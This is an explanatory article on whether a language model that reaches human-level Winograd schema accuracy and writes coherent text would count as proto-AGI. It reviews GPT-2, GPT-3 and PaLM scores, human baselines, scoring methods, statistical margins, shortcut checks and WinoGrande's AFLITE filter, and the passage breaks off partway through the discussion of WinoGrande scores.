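# Whether a Language Model with Human-Level Winograd Performance and Coherent Generation Would Count as Proto-AGI

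## The question and the terms it uses

A language model is a system trained to assign probabilities to text. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can, though definitions differ on how wide that range must be and how well the system must perform. In early 2019, the best-known language model wrote fluent English but was far worse than people at working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The standard test of that skill uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas. This gap raised the question of whether a single language model that matched people on Winograd schemas and also wrote coherent text would count as "proto-AGI", an early or incomplete form of AGI.

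Models have since met both parts of that condition, so the dispute is now about what meeting it shows. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped design the pronoun test, conclude in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that solving it does not show that a system has common sense, let alone intelligence. The disagreement is partly about evidence like this and partly about the term "proto-AGI", which has no agreed definition.

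### How one model scores a sentence and also writes one

The model that set off the discussion was GPT-2, which the company OpenAI announced in February 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe how it works. The model treats a text $x$ as a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

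$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to estimate those conditional probabilities, using 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The formula can be used to score existing sentences and compare their scores. It can also be used to generate text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Radford and colleagues say that a general language model should be able to compute the probability of any string and also generate it.

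A text generator can be given a pronoun test because it assigns probabilities to text. In the simplest method, a researcher writes the sentence out twice, once with each candidate in place of the pronoun, and takes the version the model finds more probable as its answer. The model needs no separate reasoning component and no practice on such puzzles. It can write well and still resolve pronouns poorly, because very few words on an ordinary page depend on a hard pronoun, and it can get those wrong while predicting most of the page well.

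### Winograd schemas and the case against the Turing test

The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on natural language: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Kocijan and colleagues explain that readers draw on knowledge about permits. A council that fears violence from demonstrators has a reason to refuse them a permit, whereas the demonstrators' own fear of violence would rarely be a reason to refuse.

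In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the rules in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each sentence mentions two parties of the same kind, such as two women or two objects, and contains a pronoun that could refer to either. The test-taker must decide which one the pronoun refers to. Replacing one word in the sentence with a given alternate changes the answer, but the sentence still sounds natural. In their best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase.

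Because the answer flips between the two sentences of each pair, a rule such as "pick the noun nearest the pronoun" gets one right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque and colleagues also warned against pairs that word association can settle. A sentence about a racecar zooming by a school bus because it was going so fast is a bad item, since "racecar" goes with "fast" far more than "school bus" does. They argued that without such items, and as long as nobody had posted the answers on the web, access to a huge body of text would probably not help much, and a contestant would have to work out what is going on in the sentence.

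Levesque and colleagues proposed Winograd schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell it from a person after a long typed conversation. They accepted Turing's premise that intelligent behaviour in typed English is enough, but they distrusted conversation as the test. A machine has to pretend to be a person to pass, since an honest answer to "How tall are you?" would give it away. Conversation also makes it easy to hide a lack of understanding. ELIZA, a simple program from 1966, convinced some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist, a role in which one can say very little. Winning programs in the Loebner competition, a restricted Turing test with five-minute conversations, relied on jokes and canned small talk and avoided direct answers. Judges may also disagree, even with a long transcript. A Winograd schema avoids these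 problems because the machine picks one of two answers, which a script can mark.

They rejected another short test, the captcha, for a reason that bears on the proto-AGI question. Captchas, in which website visitors read distorted digits, separated people from machines very well at the time. But they wrote that a program that had learned from an enormous database of distorted digits might do as well as people, and that the task would be too limited to support a general conclusion. One could object to a test of pronouns on the same grounds. Their defence was that a schema can be about anything. Kocijan and colleagues recall the belief behind this defence, that a system able to reason with the knowledge in the schemas would also know a good deal more and have some way of acquiring the rest. At a conference in 2012, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier raised the worry as a thought experiment,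 asking them whether a system's success at the challenge would be enough to convince them that it was intelligent.

### GPT-2 in February 2019

The thought experiment stayed hypothetical for some years. When researchers ran the challenge as a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. GPT-2 changed attitudes, at first because of its prose. One sample that drew a lot of notice was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which the model continued from a two-sentence opening. OpenAI needed ten tries to get this sample, which *GPT-2: what does it mean?* (2019) reprints in full. It reads like science journalism, with a named biologist from the University of La Paz, quotations and a theory of the animals' origins. It also contradicts itself, saying that the unicorns are named for "their distinctive horn" and, in the next sentence, that they have four horns.

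OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) reports that GPT-2's samples could stay coherent for a page or more, but that the model also repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half the samples were reasonable, and on technical subjects it could do badly. The design allowed little more than a page or two of coherent text, because GPT-2 conditions on at most 1,024 tokens, which is several hundred words of English, and nothing further back can affect what it writes next. If coherent generation means long text that stays consistent about who is who, what happened and what follows, then GPT-2 did not meet that half of the condition either.

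The shortfall on pronouns was easier to measure. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 scored 70.70% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human figure of "92%+". On the set's 273 questions, that is about 193 right answers for GPT-2, 174 for the earlier system, and 251 or more for people. GPT-2 therefore closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the old record and people. Nineteen extra right answers on such a small test are weak evidence for any broad claim, but the result was more interesting because OpenAI had not trained the model on the task.

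Some readers took GPT-2 as evidence about timelines, meaning forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in a series of posts that it was a significant step towards AGI, and The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* mentions a podcast from his blog titled "GPT-2 as a step towards General Intelligence". *GPT-2: what does it mean?* reports his thesis second-hand as the claim that all intelligence is predictive modelling, so AGI lies further along the path GPT-2 is already on. The post disputes this, arguing that only a social actor with interests can write something that works as an intervention in human affairs, and that GPT-2's architecture is not a precursor to such an actor.

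### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and a well-known sceptic of AI risk, was largely responsible for bringing the Winograd score into the argument about timelines. In early 2020 *MIT Technology Review* published an article in which he asked what would alert people that superintelligence was near. The post *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, on the forum LessWrong, reprints the article with objections between the paragraphs.

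Etzioni proposed watching for what he called canaries in the coal mine, new capabilities that would give early warning of larger breakthroughs. They included AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars at human level, and AI doctors. He ruled out the full Turing test because a machine that passes it has already reached human level, but he thought a limited version might serve. To show how far off even that was, he tried a variant of the trophy schema on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He said that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer, and Etzioni wrote that an AI that cannot tell what "it" means is not about to take over the world.

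Etzioni's canary was a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. He used the Winograd schema only as a quick way to show that Alexa could not hold one. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, shortened the point to "Limited versions of the Turing test (like Winograd Schemas)", and with that wording a Winograd score starts to look like a warning sign in its own right. That reading reverses Etzioni's argument. He argued that a system that cannot resolve the pronoun lacks something it needs, which does not imply that a system that can resolve it has everything it needs.

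A commenter on the LessWrong post used the score this way, arguing that by Etzioni's own metric GPT-2 had already closed a significant part of the gap with humans, moving from 63% to 71% when humans score about 92%. The commenter called this "a good object lesson in how the speed of progress can surprise you". Those figures were out of date when the comment appeared. According to the timeline in Kocijan and colleagues, a system with extra training on problems of this kind had reached 90.1% on the same 273 sentences in November 2019, which if anything strengthens the commenter's point about speed.

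A more skeptical view in the thread is that human-level accuracy on Winograd schemas would be much less impressive than passing a Turing test run by an expert who knows about the schemas and is practised at adversarial questions, because the schemas' rigid format and narrow range of problems make them more vulnerable to Goodhart's law (a measure stops working well once people aim at it). The post agreed with Etzioni that the collapse of most of these canaries would mean human-level AI was close, but argued that preparation should therefore begin before any of them collapsed, whereas Etzioni expected "ample time" afterwards. Etzioni returned to the signs of approaching AGI that October in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), and *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) developed the general idea into a method for identifying early warning signs.

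### The hypothetical and three readings of "proto-AGI"

The condition is that one system reaches human-level accuracy on Winograd schemas and generates coherent text. "One system" rules out pairing a specialist pronoun solver with a separate writer. "Human-level" means the accuracy of people who answered the same questions, so the claim must include a human score. OpenAI's figure for human accuracy was 92% or more, while Kocijan and colleagues say that readers should come close to 100%. The condition does not require memory, goals, vision or the ability to learn new skills.

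Pairing the two criteria makes some sense. Fluent text alone might be the kind of bluff that Levesque and colleagues complained about in the Loebner programs, and a high Winograd score alone might come from a trick that works only on pronouns. A system that does both is harder to dismiss on either ground, although both are still tests of language.

Whether it would be proto-AGI depends on what the speaker means, and people use the term in at least three ways.

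Proto-AGI can mean a system that is already general but weak. The forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* has replies under the heading "Proto-AGI/First Generation AGI", as if the two were the same thing. GPT-2 gives some idea of weak generality, since it could attempt many tasks but did most of them badly. Radford and colleagues found that, with no training on any of the tasks, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems on a reading comprehension test, answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, wrote summaries that barely outscored three random sentences from the article, and translated English into French slightly worse than word-by-word substitution does. Under this definition, breadth matters most, and a pronoun test and a page of good prose are rather little evidence of it.

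**One missing part away from AGI.** Anyone who uses the term this way has to name the missing part, and the candidates differ. According to Etzioni, a machine would have to frame its own learning problems. *Building AGI Using Language Models*, a post about GPT-2's successor GPT-3, points out that the model has no memory of past interactions and cannot follow goals, which makes two missing parts rather than one. Meeting the condition would be evidence that common sense about everyday situations is not the missing part, but it would not rule out the other candidates.

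**A base on which someone could build AGI.** *Building AGI Using Language Models* is closest to this sense. It argues that a program that plays Go has information about the board, whereas natural language encodes information about the entire world, so by harnessing the world model inside a language model "it may be possible to build a proto-AGI". The proto-AGI in that sentence is the system someone builds using the language model, rather than the model itself. A model could lack nearly everything that AGI requires and still be a good base, so test scores are only indirect evidence of whether it is one. Direct evidence would be a working system that someone had built on such a model.

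## Establishing that a model scores at human level on Winograd schemas

GPT-2's 70.7% and the human figure of "92%+" come from different procedures. People read each question and picked an answer, while GPT-2 assigned probabilities that a researcher's program turned into answers. A claim that a model has reached human level therefore depends on how the researcher did the conversion and on which people took the test. The test is also so short that a handful of questions can determine whether a model reaches the human score.

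### From probabilities to an answer

WSC273, the standard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, has 273 sentences. For each one, the researcher puts the two candidates in place of the pronoun in turn and takes the version the model finds more probable, but there is more than one probability to compare. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, compared two options. Call the words of the sentence $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the position of the pronoun $k$, and the candidate $c$. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence:

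$$\text{Score}_{\text{full}}(c) = P(w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, c, w_{k+1}, \dots, w_n)$$

Partial scoring uses only the words after the candidate, given everything up to and including it:

$$\text{Score}_{\text{partial}}(c) = P(w_{k+1}, \dots, w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, c)$$

In the trophy sentence, partial scoring asks how likely "is too big" is after "because the trophy", and compares that with how likely it is after "because the suitcase". The product rule for probabilities shows what full scoring adds:

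$$\text{Score}_{\text{full}}(c) = P(w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}) \times P(c \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}) \times \text{Score}_{\text{partial}}(c)$$

The opening words are the same in both versions, so their probability cannot affect the choice. That leaves the middle term, which is the probability of the candidate given the words before it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives "suitcase" a probability of 0.03 and "trophy" 0.01, because "trophy" is a rarer word, and that "is too big" has a probability of 0.004 after "trophy" and 0.002 after "suitcase". Partial scoring picks the trophy by two to one. Full scoring multiplies each candidate's two probabilities, gets 0.00004 for the trophy and 0.00006 for the suitcase, and picks the suitcase.

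Trinh and Le found errors of just this kind. Of 102 questions that one of their models got wrong under full scoring, partial scoring corrected 64. The net gain was smaller, presumably because partial scoring also got some questions wrong that full scoring had got right. One of their word-level models rose from 53.8% to 56.4% on WSC273, a gain of seven questions. Full scoring did better on a different set of 60 pronoun problems, and they used it there, attributing the reversal to the set's small size. Choosing the scoring rule after seeing the results slightly inflates a system's score. That hardly matters at 56%, but it could matter for a model within a few questions of the human score. OpenAI used partial scoring for both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

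### Testing a model as it stands or training it first

A score is "zero-shot" if the model has had no examples of the task. Few-shot prompting puts some solved examples in the text before the question, without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on problems like those in the test.

Zero-shot and few-shot scores are much better evidence of generality than fine-tuned scores, because the same model resolves the pronouns, writes the stories and translates the French. Fine-tuning adapts the model to one kind of question, and researchers seldom check what else the new version can still do. Kocijan and colleagues add that a fine-tuned model may be able to use its knowledge only for that task. It might use the fact that small objects fit into large containers to resolve a pronoun, but fail to use it anywhere else.

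One defence of fine-tuning is that it mostly teaches a model the question format, and format certainly has a large effect. GPT-3 scored 88.6% on WSC273 with a few examples and partial scoring. It scored 80.1% with 32 examples on the Winograd sentences in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. There, the model has to judge whether a given pronoun and noun refer to the same thing, yes or no, instead of choosing between two candidates. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports still lower scores for three later models in the GPT-3 family. Prompted with Winograd sentences and no examples, they scored 50.7%, 52.1% and 61.5%, where guessing would score 50%.

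A model's probabilities can favour the right candidate far more often than the model gives the right answer when asked. Partial scoring measures the probabilities, so it is a fair test of what a language model has learned from text, but a generous one if "human-level" means doing what the human test-takers did.

### What people score

Levesque and colleagues designed the schemas to have answers obvious to a human reader, and for years the assumption was that people would get nearly all of them right. David Bender tested this in 2015. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) report in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* that he recruited 403 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person answered 40 questions, averaging 15 seconds per question, and overall they got 92.1% right.

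Davis and colleagues then ran their own test, on paper, with 21 fluent English speakers from New York University's computer science community, 14 of whom were not native speakers. They wrote 89 new schemas and split them into two sets, so that nobody saw both sentences of a pair. Nine people took each set. The average scores were 92% and 93%, and individual scores ranged from 84% to 100%.

An answer counts as right here if it matches the one the test's designers intended, and some of the misses were the designers' fault. For three of the 178 sentences, fewer than half the readers chose the intended answer. Scoring the majority answer of the nine readers, instead of averaging their individual scores, gives 99% on one set and 98% on the other from the same data. This difference in scoring explains most of the gap between "about 92%" and "nearly 100%". The average reader misses about one question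 in twelve, but different readers mostly miss different questions, so the majority is rarely wrong.

Dropping bad questions also raises the human score. Davis and colleagues gave their readers 108 pronoun problems from literary sources as well, and the average score was 91%. The same readers scored 96.75% on the 60 problems kept for a competition. Davis and colleagues note that the higher figure is not a sound estimate, because they chose those 60 problems partly for the readers' agreement on them. They suggested 90% as a conservative bar for "near human" ability in the competition.

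Other estimates of human accuracy fall both above and below that. Kocijan and colleagues list 96.1% on WNLI, a related set of Winograd sentences, and 94% on WinoGrande, a much larger crowdsourced set. The lowest figure, 86.5%, is for WSC273. It comes from a footnote in a 2018 paper on gender bias, which does not describe the method, and Kocijan and colleagues call it anomalous. They expect readers to score near 100%, and they hold an AI to that standard rather than to any of these averages. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) puts human accuracy at 92–96%.

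It would help if researchers gave people and models the same questions under the same conditions. Petersen and Spalek (2025) built a German set for this purpose in *A German WSC dataset comparing coreference resolution by humans and machines*, with ten participants per item, and recorded accuracy, confidence and response times. For WSC273, the closest equivalent is Bender's 92.1%, which is probably the fairest single estimate of an ordinary person's accuracy at ordinary speed.

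### What 273 questions can settle

Suppose a model scores 90% on WSC273. If the 273 sentences are a sample of all the schemas someone might have written, the model's accuracy on the wider population could be somewhat higher or lower. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{273}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 percentage points, which gives a range from 86.4% to 93.6%. (The formula treats the answers as independent. They are not quite, because the sentences come in pairs, so the margin is approximate.) Bender's 92.1% falls inside the range, and so does the odd 86.5%. A model at 90% may be as good as the average test-taker, or better, or several points worse. The data cannot separate these cases, and "not detectably different from people" is a weaker claim than "as good as people", though headlines tend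 to treat them as the same.

Against a standard of nearly 100% the result is clear, because 27 wrong answers are far too many.

Shrinking the margin of error to two points would take about 865 sentences. Ernest Davis wrote most of the original collection, and according to Kocijan and colleagues he could reliably produce three schemas an hour and almost never more. They defend the set's small size by its purpose, which was to tell machines from people. When machines scored around 50% and people around 95%, even 100 questions would have done that with near certainty. The test became too short only when models came within a few points of people.

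On a small test, trying several models also raises the chance that one scores well by luck. Kocijan and colleagues quote a calculation by Trichelair and others that the best of ten classifiers answering at random has a better than one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. Several early results on WSC273 were around 55%.

### Scoring by pairs

In the original plan, a contestant would see one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. WSC273 includes both sentences, so we can also measure how often a model gets the whole pair right. This is harder and more directly tests what the schemas are for. Random guessing and a rule that ignores the changed word, such as "always pick the first noun", both score 50% on single sentences, but guessing gets 25% of pairs right and the rule gets none.

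The two scores constrain each other. Let $a$ be the share of pairs with both answers right, $d$ the share with both wrong, and $p$ the accuracy on single sentences. Then

$$a = 2p - 1 + d$$

so a model with 90% on single sentences must complete at least 80% of pairs and can complete at most 90%. In the worst case, it ignores the changed word in one pair out of five.

*Back to Square One* (2021) reports both kinds of score for several models that had no training on the task. RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, got 73.9% of single sentences and 47.8% of pairs right. With $p$ at 73.9%, $2p - 1 = 47.8\%$, so $d$ is zero. This means the model never got both sentences of a pair wrong, and it must have chosen the same candidate twice in the remaining 52% of pairs. BERT-large, an older model of the same type, scored above chance on single sentences, at 61.4%, but got only 23.9% of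 pairs right, slightly fewer than guessing would.

Trinh and Le had looked for sensitivity to the changed word differently, by comparing the two versions of each sentence word by word to see where the probabilities diverged most. In 115 of the 178 questions their systems answered correctly, the changed word was among the top two. This is encouraging, but in just over a third of the correct answers, the word that was supposed to settle the question was not among the main influences.

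OpenAI reported GPT-3's Winograd scores for single sentences. GPT-3's zero-shot score of 88.3% means that it resolved both sentences correctly for between 76.6% and 88.3% of pairs. The human studies do not provide a good comparison for pair scores either, since Davis and colleagues deliberately kept each reader from seeing both sentences of a pair.

### The scores from 2016 to 2022

The record is easy to misread because people use "the Winograd Schema Challenge" for several sets of questions. In the table, WSC273 is the original set, and the method column shows whether each system was trained for the task.

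| Date | System | Questions | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Best competition entry | 60 pronoun problems | 58.3% | Built for the competition |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 combined models | WSC273 | 63.7% | Zero-shot |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | WSC273 | 70.7% | Zero-shot |
| May 2019 | BERT (Kocijan) | WSC273 | 72.5% | Fine-tuned |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa (Sakaguchi) | WSC273 | 90.1% | Fine-tuned |
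| May 2020 | GPT-3 | WSC273 | 88.3–89.7% | Zero-shot to few-shot |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | SuperGLUE | 80.1% | Few-shot |
| April 2022 | PaLM | SuperGLUE | 89.1% | Zero-shot |

The 2016 competition never reached its Winograd schemas. Good schemas are hard to write, so the organisers saved them for a second round and used 60 pronoun problems in the first, most of them from published texts. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz) sets out a plan to require 90%, or a score within three points of the agreement among human annotators, whichever was greater. The final report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz), gives the rule for the $25,000 prize as at least 90% and no more than 5% below human performance.

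None of the six systems entered came close. The best two got 35 of the 60 questions right (58.3%), after the organisers corrected some punctuation that had caused errors. Some questions had as many as five possible answers, and one contestant's account, *winograd schema challenge 2016 results* (2019), puts the score for guessing at 45%. With only 60 questions, the margin of error on the top score is more than 12 points, so even the winners were barely distinguishable from guessing. The contestant also noticed that several American universities that had reported success rates over 70% did not enter. Some reported successes did not extend to other schemas. Kocijan and colleagues describe a 2015 system that scored 69% on a selected subset of the schemas but fell to chance when other researchers tried it on a different subset. The sponsor withdrew the prize in 2018.

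Trinh and Le's result that year was the first sign that plain language models might do better than hand-built knowledge. They scored 63.7% on the full WSC273, where the previous best they cite was 52.8%. Their score was helped by training data chosen with the test in mind. Four of their 14 models had trained on about a million web documents that Trinh and Le selected for sharing phrases with the test questions, although the selection did not use the answers. GPT-2, a single model trained on general web text, scored higher than the 14 models combined.

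Kocijan reached 72.5% three months later by fine-tuning BERT on pronoun problems. That is five more correct answers than GPT-2, well within the margin of error. The survey he later co-wrote describes his system as having "achieved what was close to human performance", which is a generous description of 72.5% and shows how loosely the phrase can be used. The large jump came in November 2019, when Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and reached 90.1%. A system had already scored 89% that June, but on WNLI, which rewrites the schemas as questions about whether one sentence follows from another. WNLI scores can't be read as WSC273 scores. One system from 2019 scored 89% on WNLI and 75.1% on WSC273.

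GPT-3 then nearly matched the fine-tuned record without any fine-tuning. Its scores with no examples, one example and several examples correspond to 241, 245 and 242 right answers, against 246 for RoBERTa. Adding examples made no real difference. OpenAI found some of the test sentences in GPT-3's training data but judged that they had little effect on its score.

PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, has the most confusingly labelled score. The blogger Philosophy Bear, in *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it*, writes that PaLM "scored ~96% on the Winograd Schema test" and uses this to argue that its common sense is human or very close to it. Philosophy Bear does not specify which test, but goes on to mention that the benchmark's creators set the human bar at 100 when they moved from GLUE to SuperGLUE, which suggests that the score is for SuperGLUE's Winograd sentences,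 not WSC273. *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) lists PaLM's published zero-shot score on those sentences as 89.1%, so the 96% is most likely a fine-tuned score. If so, it is weak evidence of what PaLM could do without fine-tuning, and it is not comparable to GPT-2's 70.7% or Bender's 92.1%. SuperGLUE's training questions also overlap heavily with WSC273, so a model fine-tuned on them has already been trained on much of the older test.

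### When one model first met both halves

RoBERTa scored at human level on Winograd schemas in November 2019, but it fills in blanks and does not write extended text. The first serious candidate is GPT-3, from May 2020. It wrote fluent passages several paragraphs long and could condition on 2,048 tokens, twice as many as GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged that its longer samples still lost coherence and sometimes contradicted themselves, so GPT-3 meets the coherent-generation requirement only if a few consistent paragraphs are enough.

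Whether GPT-3 performs at human level on Winograd schemas depends on the human baseline. It comfortably beats the 86.5% figure, but that is the least trustworthy human score available. Its best score, 245 correct answers, is one answer short of 90% and seven short of Bender's 92.1%, though its margin of error includes 92.1%. GPT-3 clearly fails to meet the standard of nearly 100%.

May 2020 is the most defensible date if "human level" means roughly as accurate as a paid stranger spending 15 seconds on each question. Requiring the model to score 92.1% without fine-tuning means looking for a later date. PaLM's 89.1% does not settle that date, because it was measured on sentences that Kocijan and colleagues treat as the same set as WNLI, where people score 96.1%. WSC273 is also not much use for dating a stricter standard, because most papers that followed the release of WinoGrande tested their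 systems only on WinoGrande, which is larger but has many questions that Kocijan and colleagues consider worse.

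## Checking whether the score reflects common sense or shortcuts

A model can pick the right candidate without knowing much about the situation in the sentence. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", paired with a version that ends in "slower". A model trained on a lot of English has learned that "sports car" goes with "fast" and "mail truck" with "slow", so it can get both sentences right without knowing what passing is.

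A clue like this is a shortcut. Scoring by pairs does not catch it, because the association gives the right answer both times, but exchanging the vehicles does. If the mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster, "it" is the mail truck, and a model that relies on the association will still pick the sports car. Other shortcuts need different checks, so a judge should run several checks on any high score.

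### Removing the questions that word association solves

Levesque and colleagues had banned questions that word association can settle, but they had no systematic way to enforce the ban. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, had people check WSC273 for violations, and they marked 37 of its 273 sentences (13.5%). In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which word association can settle because people repair roofs, not trees. Kocijan and colleagues describe another, about a man who has sold his house, bought a new one and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. In May 2021, a Google search returned 481,000 results for moving out of "his old house" and two for "his new house".

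In a later revision of their paper, Trichelair and colleagues tested GPT-2. The largest version they tested got 91.9% of the marked sentences right and 65.7% of the others. Trinh and Le's 14 combined models got 83.8% and 60.6%. Despite these large gaps, removing the marked sentences lowers GPT-2's overall score by only three and a half points, because there are few of them.

A system that got all 37 of these sentences right and guessed on the rest would score about 57%, which would account for several of the early results but falls far short of 90%. In *Back to Square One*, Yanai Elazar and colleagues report that RoBERTa, after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, scored 89.7% with the marked sentences included and 89.5% without them. The model did about as well on the questions where the annotators saw no shortcut, so finding a shortcut in some questions does not show that a model solved the others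 by shortcuts.

But the annotators could only mark associations they noticed. Elazar and colleagues looked for others by removing so much of each sentence that they expected nobody could answer it properly. One version deletes both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". In both versions, the model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The table gives the share of pairs in which the same fine-tuned RoBERTa got both sentences right.

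| Text given to the model | WSC273 | WSC273 without the marked sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 79.4% | 79.1% | 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 40.4% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Pronoun clause only | 33.9% | 25.0% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On WSC273, the model did better than guessing on sentence fragments that make no sense, so more sentences in the set give away their answers than the 37 the annotators found. But even if every pair it solved from fragments counts as a shortcut, it solved another 39% of pairs only when given the whole sentence. Some of its success with fragments may also reflect a kind of knowledge. If a person were told that something "doesn't fit into" something else because it is too large, and had to choose between a trophy and a suitcase, they would probably choose the trophy, since trophies go into suitcases more often than the reverse.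 Elazar and colleagues assumed that people would fail on these fragments and did not test whether they would.

### Swapping the candidates

Trichelair and colleagues also applied the test from the sports car example, in which the two candidates swap places. In one of their sentences, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie although "she saw that she was open". When the names are swapped, the first "she" refers to Janie instead of Emma. Some sentences stop making sense when swapped, such as one about a person who has broken ankles and walks with crutches. Three native English speakers removed these cases, which left 131 sentences, a little under half the set.

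Trinh and Le's combined models scored 63.4% on these sentences before the swap and 53.4% after it. The swap should have changed their answer every time, but it did so in only 44% of cases. In the rest, they chose the same name or noun even though its role in the sentence had changed. GPT-2 did better, changing its answer in 63% of cases, and its score fell from 67.9% to 61.8%.

A program can change its answer every time the candidates are swapped and still often be wrong. One program in the comparison searched the web for evidence about the verbs and ignored the candidates' identities, so it was consistent by design, but its accuracy was under 60%. Passing the swap test rules out one kind of shortcut but doesn't show that the model understands the sentence.

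All of these systems are older than the ones that scored around 90%. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) mentions a newer and harder variant by Han and others (2024), who replaced the candidates with ones whose word associations favor the wrong answer. Accuracy also fell on that variant.

### Building WinoGrande

By 2019, models were scoring around 90% on variants of the challenge. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked whether the models had acquired common sense or were exploiting quirks of a small test. To find out, they built a much larger test and a program to remove such quirks.

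Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the WinoGrande questions as pairs of twin sentences, earning 40 cents per pair. The sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of their words. To keep the topics varied, each pair also had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Three other workers then checked each of the resulting 77,000 questions. About 53,000 were kept because most of the checkers chose the intended answer, found it unambiguous and could not get it from the words around the pronoun alone.

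People can spot a bad question, but they are poor at spotting a pattern that runs through thousands of them. Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote a filtering algorithm called AFLITE to detect such patterns.

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard those questions.
2. Use this model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question inside the network.
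3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier, which simply takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the right option. Test it on all the questions outside the 10,000. Repeat with fresh random picks until there are 64 classifiers.
4. Score each question $e$ by how often the classifiers got it right:

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } e}{\text{all predictions for } e}$$

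5. Remove the 500 highest-scoring questions, provided that they score at least 0.75.
6. Start again from step 3 with what is left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 questions or when no more than 10,000 remain.

The rationale is that a weighted sum does no reasoning about trophies and suitcases, so if it can find the answer, the question contains a pattern that gives the answer away. In one question that the filter removed, a monkey loves playing with the balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. The positive word "exciting" matches the positive verb "loves", which points to the balls. In one that the filter kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

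The filter left 12,282 questions, of which 1,267 form the validation set and 1,767 the test set. WinoGrande also includes the roughly 31,000 rejected questions as extra training data, which is why its size is usually given as 44,000.

The monkey example also shows that AFLITE may remove questions that test common sense, since knowing that animals play with what excites them is common sense, though of a very simple kind. A linear classifier may succeed because a question is flawed or because RoBERTa's embedding already encodes a correct interpretation of the situation, and AFLITE removes the question in both cases. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, add that a filter built on one model's embeddings may make a test hard for that model but not for its successors.

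### Scores on WinoGrande and flaws in its questions

At first the filter seemed to have worked. Trinh and Le's models, which had beaten chance on WSC273, scored 50.9%. RoBERTa scored 79.1% when trained on all of the roughly 41,000 training questions and about 59% when trained on 800 of them. It scored 50.0% when it could use only the words next to the blank. People scored 94.0%, but that figure is the majority vote of three workers on each question, so the typical person was probably somewhat closer to the models.

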